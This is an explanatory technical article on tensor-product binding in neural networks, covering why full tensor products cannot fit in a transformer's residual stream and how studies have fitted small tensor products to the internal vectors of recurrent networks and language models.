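# The cost of full tensor-product binding and its low-rank approximations in transformer heads

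## Binding, vectors and attention heads

In neural networks, binding means combining two vectors so that it can be recovered which went with which. A network that handles language needs to do this because a sentence's meaning depends on who did what to whom as well as on which words occur in it. One exact method is the tensor product, a table of every product of an entry from one vector with an entry from the other. For vectors of width $d$, the table has $d^2$ entries. A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, keeps only $d$ numbers for each word or word fragment, so it has no room for the whole table. Transformers can still easily tell "Ann loves Bob" from "Bob loves Ann", partly because their attention heads, the components that compare one position in a text with another, perform some of the tensor product's function with low-rank matrices. These matrices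 respond to only a few directions in a vector.

### The binding problem

Neural networks represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Representing a sentence by simply adding up its word vectors loses the word order. Suppose a toy network represents Ann as (1, 0, 2), loves as (0, 3, 1) and Bob as (2, 1, 0). "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" then both add up to (3, 4, 3), so no later step can work out from the sum alone who loves whom, however long the vectors are.

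Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, illustrate the same failure with digits. A plain sum for the sequence 2, 1, 7 is also the sum for 2, 7, 1, so a network could not use it to reverse sequences. This problem has an older name, the "superposition catastrophe", which Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) illustrate with pairs in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*. If the patterns for *a* and *b* are activated to represent one pair, and then those for *b* and *c* to represent another, the three active patterns are the same as for the pair *a*, *c* and a single *b*. The survey also cites the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who in 2002 put binding first among four challenges to neural-network accounts of language. His second challenge, the "problem of two", is closely related. A representation of a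 scene with a little star and a big star has to keep the two apart while marking both as stars.

One fix is to give every combination of word and slot its own vector, such as one for Ann-as-subject and an unrelated one for Ann-as-object. Zhang and McCoy object that natural language would require far too many vectors. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and only ten slots, the network would need 1.28 million. They also object that this approach doesn't capture how the combinations are related, since nothing in the two vectors marks both as Ann.

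The alternative is to represent the slot separately from what occupies it. A *role* is a slot in a structure, such as "subject", and a *filler* is the content that occupies it, such as "Ann". "Ann loves Bob" becomes three pairs, which the network binds one by one and then adds together. With ∘ standing for whatever binding operation the network has:

$$s = \text{Ann} \circ \text{subject} + \text{loves} \circ \text{verb} + \text{Bob} \circ \text{object}$$

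Adding several representations into one vector in this way is called *superposition*. The operation ∘ cannot itself be addition, because Ann + subject + Bob + object is the same vector as Bob + subject + Ann + object, so the sum would not show who is the subject and who is the object. The filler's contribution has to depend on its role, which is why most binding operations resemble multiplication.

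*Unbinding* is the reverse step, which recovers a filler from the bound representation given its role. For example, unbinding $s$ with "subject" should return Ann. As Kleyko and colleagues point out, unbinding from a superposition usually returns Ann plus some noise, called *cross-talk*, from the other pairs in the sum. The common remedy is a clean-up step, which compares the noisy answer with a list of known fillers and takes the nearest.

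Vector-symbolic architectures, also called hyperdimensional computing, are a family of models built on these operations. The ideas date from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when researchers wanted to represent symbolic structures such as sentences, sequences and trees in the long vectors of neural networks. In the simplest case, each basic symbol gets a random vector, and the model builds compound structures by binding and superposing these vectors. The models differ mainly in how they bind. Some multiply two vectors entry by entry, some shuffle the filler's entries in an order that stands for the role, and Holographic Reduced Representations, perhaps the best-known member of the family, use circular convolution. All of these methods return a vector as wide as each input, so a bound pair can serve as a filler in a larger structure. Tensor product representations also belong to the family,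 but their width grows with every binding.

### Dot products, independence and rank

The *dot product* of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 2, 3) and (4, 0, −1) it is 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. It is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles, or *orthogonal*. Two random vectors of length 1 and width 4,096 typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016, which is close enough to zero for many purposes. A space of width $d$ has at most $d$ exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $d$. A superposition can therefore hold items drawn from a set much larger than its width, with some cross-talk.

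A set of vectors is *linearly independent* if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are independent, but adding (3, 2) makes the set dependent, because (3, 2) is the first plus twice the second. In a space of width $d$, an independent set has at most $d$ vectors.

Unbinding often requires only that the role vectors be linearly independent, which is a weaker condition than orthogonality. For example, the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1) are not orthogonal, but the vector (1, −1) has dot product 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, so it can pick out only the subject. Zhang and McCoy show that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the roles are linearly independent, and that they recover the fillers from a tensor product without error.

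A matrix turns one vector into another by taking the dot product of the input with each of its rows. Its *rank* is the number of independent directions it acts on. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1 and every output is a multiple of (1, 2). The input (2, −1) gives zero, so two inputs that differ by a multiple of it give the same output. A large matrix of low rank discards nearly all the dimensions of its input in this way.

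The *singular value decomposition* takes any matrix apart into pieces of rank 1. Each piece is the outer product of two unit-length vectors (the tensor product of two vectors, laid out as a matrix) times a non-negative number, the *singular value*, which gives its weight. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 3 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

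The singular values are 3 and 1, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones, here 2. Dropping the smaller piece leaves a matrix with 1.5 in every position, so each entry is off by 0.5. No other rank-1 matrix comes closer to the original. This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem, which Taylor (2024) states in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*. Keeping the $k$ largest singular values gives the best rank-$k$ approximation, and the error depends only on the singular values left out. A singular value of 0.001 adds as much to the rank as one of 3, so a matrix can have full rank and still behave almost exactly like one of rank 1.

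### The residual stream and one attention head

A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector of width $d$. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the *residual stream* as a shared channel that holds one vector of width $d$ at each position. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear projection (a multiplication by a matrix), computes an output, and adds it to the vector. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, which makes it a superposition in the sense above. A layer's output stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

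Space in the residual stream is scarce. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single multilayer perceptron, a layer that works on each position separately, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and a model has dozens of these layers. Some 2026 models have altered the plain running sum. According to Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, DeepSeek V4 widens the residual path, and Kimi K3 lets layers draw on earlier layers' outputs with learned weights.

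Attention layers are the ones that move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their results to the stream independently. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ and $d_h$ for the head width. One head then computes its output at position $i$ as follows:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a *query*, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a vector of only $d_h$ numbers.
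2. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$, it computes a *key*, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a *value*, $v_j = W_V x_j$, also of width $d_h$.
3. It scores each position $j$ by the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$. Implementations usually divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which keeps them in a moderate range.
4. The *softmax* function turns the scores into weights: it raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1.
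5. It adds up the values, each times its weight, to get a result vector $r_i$.
6. It multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the vector back to width $d$, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

For example, suppose a head of width 2 processes "Ann loves Bob". The query at the last word, "Bob", is (1, 1), and the keys are (2, 0) for Ann, (0, 1) for loves and (1, −1) for Bob. The scores are 2, 1 and 0 (leaving out the division in step 3), and softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the result is about (2.09, 0.82), which is mostly Ann's value mixed with some of the other two.

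Elhage and colleagues stress that the head does two separable jobs. The query and key matrices determine which positions information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves and where in the stream it is written. Queries and keys are used only in their dot product, so the first job depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the combined matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$, the *query-key matrix*, whose rank is at most $d_h$.

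A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position, so it does not have to add a whole sentence into one vector at the start, and it avoids the simplest form of the binding problem there. The problem returns when heads collect information about several words at a single position. For example, if the residual stream at the final full stop contains information about both Ann and Bob, it must also encode which one is the subject.

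### The running sizes

The worked examples from here on use a model width of 4,096 and 32 query heads of width 128, the sizes in Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the model width and the number of heads. The head width follows from the usual rule of dividing the first by the second, so 4,096 / 32 = 128. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same calculation for the small research model Pythia-70m, where 512 / 8 = 64. In Llama, each $W_Q$ is therefore a matrix of 128 rows and 4,096 columns, with 524,288 entries. It reduces the residual stream to 1/32 of its width before any comparison takes place.

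The running example simplifies the real model in two ways, the first of which is that it gives each head its own key projection. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key projection and each value projection. Meta chose this arrangement, called *grouped-query attention*, to speed up text generation and shrink the store of past keys and values. *Weight Patching* (2026) contrasts Llama 3.1 8B with the older Llama 2 13B, in which every query head has its own keys. Sharing makes no difference to the size of a single head's query and key, which have 128 entries either way. Across a whole layer, however, it limits the keys to at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 directions of the residual stream, against a possible 4,096 without it.

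The running example also leaves out Llama 3's position encoding. Llama 3 rotates each query and key by angles that depend on position, so that scores can vary with the distance between two tokens. At any fixed distance, the rotation is equivalent to one more 128-by-128 matrix between $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which cannot raise the rank.

Meta released Muse Glimmer 30B on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, and says that 16 query heads share each key-value head. The model card, meta-models' *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists a model width of 6,656 and a head width of 128. This head width doesn't follow the usual rule of dividing the model width by the number of heads, which would give 6,656 / 32 = 208.

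| Model | Model width | Query heads | Key-value heads | Head width | Model width ÷ head width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 768 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 128 | 32 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6,656 | 32 | 2 | 128 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 128 | 8 | 128 | 128 |

Head width has barely changed as models have grown. The largest Llama 3.1 model is four times as wide as the smallest, but its heads are no wider, so each head compares positions through a smaller share of the residual stream. Model width has also grown much more slowly than parameter count. *Kimi K3*, the model card of an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists a width of 7,168. That model has about 350 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but is less than twice as wide.

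## What a full tensor product costs

Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations in the late 1980s. Many neural networks of the time stored a structure by giving each of its slots a separate group of units. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven such groups for a window of seven letters. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky compared these groups to the registers of a conventional computer. They can't hold a structure beyond a fixed length, and they can't represent two slots as similar. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) fully describes the alternative, in which slots have their own vectors, as fillers do, and all the bound pairs share the same units.

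### Binding and unbinding "Ann loves Bob"

Suppose a structure consists of fillers $f_1, f_2, \dots$ in roles $r_1, r_2, \dots$, where each filler vector has $m$ entries and each role vector has $n$. Its tensor product representation is the sum of the outer products:

$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

$T$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, however many pairs go into the sum.

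Take the toy word vectors from before, with Ann as (1, 0, 2), loves as (0, 3, 1) and Bob as (2, 1, 0). Let the roles be (1, 0, 0) for subject, (1, 1, 0) for verb and (1, 1, 1) for object. These are linearly independent, but no two of them are orthogonal. "Ann loves Bob" then becomes

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\3&3&0\\1&1&0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2&2&2\\1&1&1\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&2\\4&4&1\\3&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

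and "Bob loves Ann" becomes

$$T' = \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&1\\4&3&0\\3&3&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column is (3, 4, 3) in both because every role vector happens to start with a 1, which makes that column the sum of the three word vectors. The other two columns hold the information about who loves whom.

Multiplying $T$ by a role's unbinding vector recovers the word bound to that role. The unbinding vector has dot product 1 with its own role and 0 with the other roles. The subject's unbinding vector, (1, −1, 0), subtracts the second column from the first and gives (1, 0, 2), which is Ann. The verb's, (0, 1, −1), subtracts the third column from the second and gives (0, 3, 1), which is loves. The object's, (0, 0, 1), picks out the third column, (2, 1, 0), which is Bob.

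The same cancellation works in general. If $u_j$ is the unbinding vector for role $j$, then

$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i \,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

because every dot product in the sum is 0 except the one for role $j$, which is 1. The derivation puts no condition on the fillers. They can be similar, identical or linearly dependent, and each still comes back without error.

Finding the unbinding vectors is a matter of inverting a matrix. Write the roles as the columns of a matrix $R$. The rows of its inverse are the unbinding vectors:

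$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If there are fewer roles than role dimensions, $R$ is not square, so we use the pseudoinverse, which generalizes the inverse to such matrices. Smolensky also describes how a network could learn the unbinding vectors. The network trains one layer of connections to activate a single unit for each role vector, with a different unit for each role. The layer's weights then form the inverse matrix, so activating one unit and sending the signal backwards through the same connections produces that role's unbinding vector.

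Multiplying $T$ by the role vector, without computing the inverse, takes less computation. When the roles are orthogonal, this returns the right filler, up to a scale factor. Otherwise the result also includes other fillers, each weighted by the dot product of its role with the one in use. In the example, the object role (1, 1, 1) has dot product 3 with itself, 2 with the verb role and 1 with the subject role, so the result is three times Bob plus twice loves plus Ann, or (7, 9, 4). The result is even worse for the subject role, which has dot product 1 with all three roles and so gives the unweighted sum of the fillers, (3, 4, 3).

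Exact unbinding is impossible if the roles are linearly dependent. Suppose the toy network adds a role for indirect objects and gives it the vector (2, 1, 0), the sum of the subject and verb roles. Binding Ann to the new role produces the same matrix as binding Ann to both subject and verb, so no later step can distinguish the two cases. A network therefore needs at least as many role dimensions as it has roles to keep separate.

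Unbinding can also amplify errors when the roles are nearly linearly dependent. The unbinding vectors for the roles (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are (1, −100) and (0, 100), so an error of 0.01 in one entry of $T$ can become an error of 1 in the filler. Zhang and McCoy's role vectors were noisy because they learned them by gradient descent. They kept the number of roles below the role dimension and computed the unbinding vectors with a regularized pseudoinverse, which limits the size of the entries but introduces a small error.

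### Storage, weights and arithmetic at width 4,096

The toy product has nine entries. If a filler and a role each take up the whole residual stream in a model of width 4,096, their product has 4,096² = 16,777,216 entries. At two bytes per number, a common precision for language models, the product takes up about 34 megabytes for one position, while the residual stream itself takes up 8 kilobytes. A text of 1,000 tokens would need about 34 gigabytes. A width of 4,096 is not unusual. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) analyzes seven language models with widths from 1,600 to 5,376, for which the full product would have between 2.6 million and 28.9 million entries.

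The second budget is for weights. If a layer computes the product in some temporary workspace, it still has to bring the result back to width $d$ before adding it to the stream. McCoy and colleagues include a step of this kind in their version of the representation. They flatten the summed product into one long vector, multiply it by a matrix $W$ and add a constant vector $b$:

$$W \,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

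$W$ has $d$ rows and $d^2$ columns. If it is dense, meaning that every output entry can depend on every entry of the product, it has $d^3$ weights, or 68.7 billion at width 4,096.

| Model | Width $d$ | Entries in the product, $d^2$ | Weights in one dense map, $d^3$ | Weights in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 768 | 590 thousand | 453 million | 124 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 68.7 billion | 8 billion |
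| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 268 million | 4.4 trillion | 405 billion |

At all three sizes, a single map of this kind would have several times as many weights as the entire model.

Much smaller systems have already run into this problem. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) notes that the linear layer after a tensor product of two $N$-wide vectors has to take $N^2$ inputs, while after entry-by-entry multiplication or circular convolution it takes only $N$. *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization* (2023) describes the Differentiable Tree Machine, which stores trees as tensor products and uses a small transformer to choose operations on them. A dense matrix shrinks each tree to the transformer's input width. In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024), Soulos, Conklin and colleagues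 replaced that matrix with attention that takes a weighted sum over the tree's nodes. The parameter count fell from 72 million to 1 million, mostly because of this change. The new version still scored 100% on all three test sets of a task that converts sentences to logical forms and back.

The third budget is for arithmetic. Forming the outer product of two vectors takes one multiplication per entry, or 16.8 million in total. One layer of the running example already does that many per token to compute its queries, since each of its 32 heads multiplies the stream by a matrix of 524,288 entries. Unbinding one role takes another 16.8 million. A transformer could therefore compute a few full products per token if it had somewhere to store them.

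The dense map makes the arithmetic impractical because it takes 68.7 billion multiplications per token, even though the network needs to apply it only once, to the sum of all the pairs. A model like Llama 3.1 8B uses each of its weights about once per token. That takes roughly 8 billion multiplications, plus the comparisons between positions, whose number grows with the length of the text. One dense map would take more than eight times as many multiplications as all the model's weights.

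### Growth with nesting

Language also puts structures inside structures. In "Carol knows that Ann loves Bob", Ann is the subject of a clause that is itself the object of "knows". Smolensky handles this by letting a role be a tensor product in its turn, so that Ann's contribution is

$$\text{Ann} \otimes \text{subject} \otimes \text{object}$$

This is a three-dimensional table of numbers. Unbinding starts with the outermost role and moves inward. Unbinding "object" leaves the matrix for the inner clause, and unbinding "subject" from that matrix leaves Ann.

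Each level of nesting multiplies the size by the role dimension $n$, so a filler of width $m$ that sits $k$ levels deep needs $m \times n^k$ numbers. With full-width fillers and roles at $d$ = 4,096, one level needs 16.8 million numbers, two need 68.7 billion and three need 281 trillion. Small roles slow this growth a great deal. With three-dimensional roles and the same fillers, one level needs 12,288 numbers, two need 36,864 and five need just under a million, which is still 243 times the width of the residual stream.

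Estimates of the size of a tensor product for realistic nesting vary with the assumed dimensions. Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026), in *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, calculate that trees of depth 5 would need about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers with vectors of width 128. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who estimated that a five-level structure would need around 10⁷ units. His figure is lower because it corresponds to about 25 dimensions per level (10⁷ is roughly 25⁵). Marcus still judged the scheme "not impossible but not terribly plausible either".

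Items at different depths also have tables of different shapes. Carol, as the subject of the main clause, contributes a matrix, which a network cannot add to a three-dimensional table. One solution is to give every position in the tree its own role vector, as the Differentiable Tree Machine does. The size is then the filler width times the number of possible positions. A binary tree with $k$ levels has $2^k - 1$ positions, so each extra level roughly doubles the size. In two datasets that Soulos and colleagues wanted to use, one of programs to translate and one of questions to turn into database queries, the trees were so deep that the original machine could not fit a single example into memory.

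Their remedy was to store only the occupied positions, as a list of fillers with their addresses. The saving is limited because the machine blends the results of several operations at every step, which gradually fills the empty positions. On the logical-form task, memory use fell from 12.3 to 9.7 gigabytes, and part of that drop came from having fewer weights. Keeping only the 1,024 largest nodes reduced memory use to 1.8 gigabytes, but accuracy on trees with unfamiliar structures dropped from 100% to 95%.

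### Three premises

Smolensky saw the problem from the beginning. The 1990 paper ends with a list of open questions, one of which is how to control the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units, perhaps by throwing some of them away. Applied to transformers, the worry becomes an argument that the full tensor product cannot fit, and the argument rests on three premises:

1. The filler and the role both use the full width of the residual stream, so each has $d$ entries.
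2. Binding must be exact for arbitrary vectors. Whatever the filler, and whichever of $d$ independent roles it occupies, unbinding must return it without error.
3. The network must store the product at one position in the stream.

Together they require $d^2$ numbers at a position that has room for $d$.

*Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* (Qiu, 2023) proves that no exact binding method uses fewer dimensions than the tensor product, as long as binding and readout are both linear in each of their inputs. Take $d$ objects and consider all $d^2$ ordered pairs. To detect each pair reliably, a network needs a linear readout that gives 1 for that pair and 0 for all the others. If one pair's bound vector were a weighted sum of the other pairs' vectors, its readout would give 0 for it instead of 1, because a linear readout that gives 0 for each of the others also gives 0 for their weighted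 sum. The $d^2$ bound vectors must therefore be linearly independent, which requires at least $d^2$ dimensions. For groups of $n$ objects, the same reasoning gives $d^n$. Qiu also derives the minimum of $d^2$ for exact unbinding of pairs of orthogonal vectors, and shows that any method that achieves it is the tensor product in different coordinates.

The argument depends on the restriction to linear operations, because a nonlinear code could in principle interleave the digits of two numbers to make one longer number, and so pack any amount of information into a single entry. This would require far more precision than the two bytes per number that language models commonly use. It would also be of little use to the rest of the network, since layers read the stream through linear projections, which cannot separate the digits. So the argument is sound for the kind of binding that a transformer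 could easily use.

Suppose first that fillers and roles do not need the full width. A 64-wide filler and a 64-wide role have a product of 4,096 entries, as do a 512-wide filler and an 8-wide role. Either product would fit in the stream with exact unbinding but leave no room for anything else. Smaller products do leave room. Zhang and McCoy, for instance, approximated the activations of language models with 128-wide fillers and 4-wide roles, whose product has only 512 entries. A dense map from such a product to a stream of width 4,096 has 2.1 million weights, less than a thirty-thousandth of the 68.7 billion for the full-width product. However, four role dimensions can keep at most four roles exactly apart, and the fillers can differ in only 128 independent ways. Whether this is enough depends on how many roles a network has to distinguish at one position, which the width of its residual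 stream does not determine.

A network can identify a word by recovering its vector just accurately enough to distinguish it from the others in its vocabulary. Pence and colleagues point out that even systems with exact unbinding usually finish with a clean-up step, and they question the need for precision that this step then discards. If exact recovery of arbitrary vectors isn't required, Qiu's lower bound no longer applies, and the bound pair can be a vector of the same width as its parts. Cross-talk then limits how many pairs the vector can hold before the clean-up step starts to return the wrong word.

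Finally, the network may never need to store the product at one position. A transformer's residual streams at different positions together already form a simple tensor product, in which each position's role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With these roles, the product is just the fillers side by side, as in NETtalk's separate groups of units. In this form, "Ann loves Bob" takes three vectors of width $d$, or 12,288 numbers. This arrangement doesn't relate the contents of two positions, but for many purposes one number is enough to do that, such as a score for how well they match. An attention head can compute that score from the two vectors without forming all 16.8 million products of their entries. The head needs weights to do this, but all positions share them, and a low-rank matrix keeps their number small.

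## Small tensor products in trained networks

A full tensor product cannot fit in the residual stream if the filler and role vectors are each as wide as the stream. The product's size is the filler width times the role width, so narrower vectors make it much smaller. Since 2018, researchers have fitted small tensor products to the internal vectors of trained networks, often closely. But a close fit can be weak evidence that a network uses tensor-product binding, because some of the fitted formulas are flexible enough to match a network that has an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role.

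### Blocks of dimensions as one-hot roles

The simplest way to keep three words apart in one vector is to reserve a block of entries for each role. With the toy words from before, "Ann loves Bob" becomes

$$(1, 0, 2 \;|\; 0, 3, 1 \;|\; 2, 1, 0)$$

This is a tensor product with *one-hot* roles (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), like the roles for separate token positions in the previous section. Each word fills one column of the matrix, and reading the columns in order gives the nine numbers above.

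Any other three independent roles of width 3 also take up nine numbers. Unbinding all three roles recovers the three blocks, so the two versions hold the same information in different coordinates. One linear layer can convert between them. Size becomes a problem only when there are many roles or wide fillers. If it holds nothing else, a stream of width 4,096 has room for 32 blocks of 128 entries, or for an exact tensor product of 128-wide fillers with 32 independent roles.

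A trained network has no reason to line up its blocks with individual entries of its vectors, so researchers pass the product through a learned matrix $W$ before they compare it with the network. To see what $W$ does to one pair, split its columns into $n$ groups $W_1, \dots, W_n$, one for each entry of the role vector. Then

$$W\,\text{vec}(f r^\top) = (r_1 W_1 + \dots + r_n W_n)\, f = A_r f$$

Each role thus has its own matrix $A_r$, and the formula for the whole sentence is

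$$A_{\text{subject}}\,\text{Ann} + A_{\text{verb}}\,\text{loves} + A_{\text{object}}\,\text{Bob} + b$$

The formula combines two assumptions. *Additivity* means that each word makes its own contribution, which depends only on the word and its role, and that the contributions add up. *Sharing* means that Ann enters every role as the same filler vector, which the role's matrix then transforms. A network could be additive without sharing if it had one vector for Ann-as-subject and an unrelated one for Ann-as-object. The formula can still fit such a network perfectly if the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, because $W$ can then send each pair to any vector. A close fit is evidence for sharing only if the fitted vectors have too few dimensions for this, or if the fit extends to pairs absent from its training data.

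### Digit sequences in recurrent networks

The method comes from *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, which applied it to recurrent networks. These read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector at each step. The networks encoded up to six digits in a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder had to produce the digits from that vector alone, in the original order or in reverse. The vector therefore had to record both the digits and their positions.

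The researchers trained a tensor-product encoder to imitate these vectors. They then gave the encoder's output to the original decoder, without retraining it, and measured how often the answer was still right. For a network that reversed its input, they tried every way of splitting 60 numbers between fillers and roles. Some of the results were:

| Filler width | Role width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
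| 2 | 30 | 4% |
| 3 | 20 | 82% |
| 5 | 12 | 90% |
| 10 | 6 | 99% |
| 12 | 5 | 67% |
| 15 | 4 | 37% |
| 20 | 3 | 14% |

With six positions, accuracy fell steeply once the roles had fewer than six dimensions. The theory predicts this because exact unbinding requires independent roles but puts no condition on the fillers. Accuracy was still 82% with ten digits represented in three filler dimensions.

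Accuracy never exceeded 0.1% without the learned matrix. At the best split, this matrix is 60 by 60, so it can linearly transform the tensor product but cannot add dimensions to it. However, ten digits in six positions make only 60 pairs, and at this split the vectors for all 60 can be linearly independent. The 99% accuracy is therefore evidence only for additivity. The 82% accuracy with three-dimensional fillers is better evidence that positions share a representation of the digits, because the ten digits then have to keep nearly the same arrangement in every position, up to a linear transformation.

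The encoder also needs the right roles. For the reversing network, roles that counted positions from the right gave 99%, while those counting from the left gave 6%. McCoy and colleagues compared role schemes on letter sequences, using four types of network and three tasks. One scheme defined a letter's role by its two neighbors, which made 729 roles, and another by its distance from both ends, which made 21. The second fitted better in all twelve combinations of network and task, although it had fewer parameters.

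Some networks were exceptions. In the 2018 experiments, no role scheme got above 18% for a network with a bidirectional encoder and decoder, perhaps because that network had not learned the copying task well itself. An encoder that gave every word the same role, and so ignored word order, matched four sentence encoders of the time almost as well as an encoder with proper roles did. The same was true of networks trained to sort digits, since sorting does not depend on the original order. The researchers concluded that a recurrent network learns this kind of structure only if its task requires it.

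A good fit also doesn't show that a network uses the full tensor product. When the researchers replaced it with entry-by-entry multiplication of 60-dimensional vectors, accuracy on the reversing network was again 99%. Entry-by-entry multiplication computes only the diagonal of the outer product, 60 of its 3,600 entries.

### Sentences in language models

Testing a transformer is harder because it has a separate vector for each token and may never need to put several words into one. McCoy and colleagues built small transformers in which the decoder received only the vector at the first position, so this vector had to hold up to six letters. On each of the three tasks, tensor products with the 21 roles above reproduced the decoder's output at least 97% of the time on average. In ordinary language models, McCoy and colleagues studied the vector at the full stop, the first position at which the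 model has processed the whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy studied the vector at the same position.

Zhang and McCoy used sentences of the form "the chef will help the pilot", with 77 nouns and five verbs, which makes 29,645 combinations. They also tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. The fits on unseen sentences were as follows, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the vectors that the formula accounts for:

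| Model | Type | Filler width × role width | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Embedding | 128 × 4 | 0.94 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding | 128 × 4 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 128 × 4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language | 256 × 4 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language | 256 × 4 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language | 256 × 4 | 0.64 |

These products have 512 or 1,024 entries, compared with 16.8 million for the product of two full-width vectors of width 4,096, but they are large for the task. With 82 words and three roles, fillers of width 128 and roles of width 4 can all be linearly independent, so the encoder could give each of the 159 word-role pairs in the data its own vector. The $R^2$ values therefore measure how well a sum of these vectors fits the model's representation of a sentence. For the language models, the sums leave between 26% and 36% of the variation unexplained. Since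 the sentences differ only in their three words, most of the unexplained variation presumably depends on combinations of words, such as a particular subject with a particular verb. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because their training does not specifically reward summarizing a sentence at its full stop.

Zhang and McCoy tested sharing by removing some pairs from the training data. In the sentence experiment, which covered only the embedding models, seven nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. The average $R^2$ was 0.95 on sentences with a missing pair and 0.97 on the rest. This test was somewhat lenient, because most of the pairs in each new sentence were familiar. Their test on sequences of six numbers was stricter, because the decoder had to get the whole sequence right. Accuracy on sequences with missing pairs averaged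 94% across six recurrent networks and ranged from 82% to 100%. These results support sharing, because an encoder that learned a separate vector for every pair would have learned none for the missing pairs.

The variation that the formula misses may not matter for identifying the words. For Qwen3-8B, Zhang and McCoy unbound each role from the vector at the full stop and picked the nearest word. This gave the correct subject 99.7% of the time, the correct verb 100% and the correct object 98.3%. Linear classifiers trained for this task did only slightly better. The gap was wider for ModernBERT, where unbinding identified 90% of subjects and a trained classifier identified 99%.

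Before unbinding, Zhang and McCoy had to undo the learned matrix $W$. In one of their tests, the network's state and the product both had 400 entries, so $W$ was square and in principle invertible. Its inverse recovered the product from the encoder's own output but not from the network's real states, even though the two were closely correlated. It failed on the real states because many of $W$'s singular values were close to zero, and inverting those amplifies small errors. They used a regularized inverse instead and chose the regularization strength by comparing the recovered products with the correct ones for a sample of inputs. Unbinding therefore required some labeled examples but no new classifier.

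The regularized inverse also worked for the recurrent networks in the main experiment, where inversion should be impossible because the product had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the state had only 256. Zhang and McCoy suspect that the product doesn't use all its dimensions, and a simple count supports this. Twenty possible tokens in six positions make 120 pairs, so the products span at most 120 directions plus a constant, well within 256. A fitted product can therefore have many more entries than the number of dimensions it uses.

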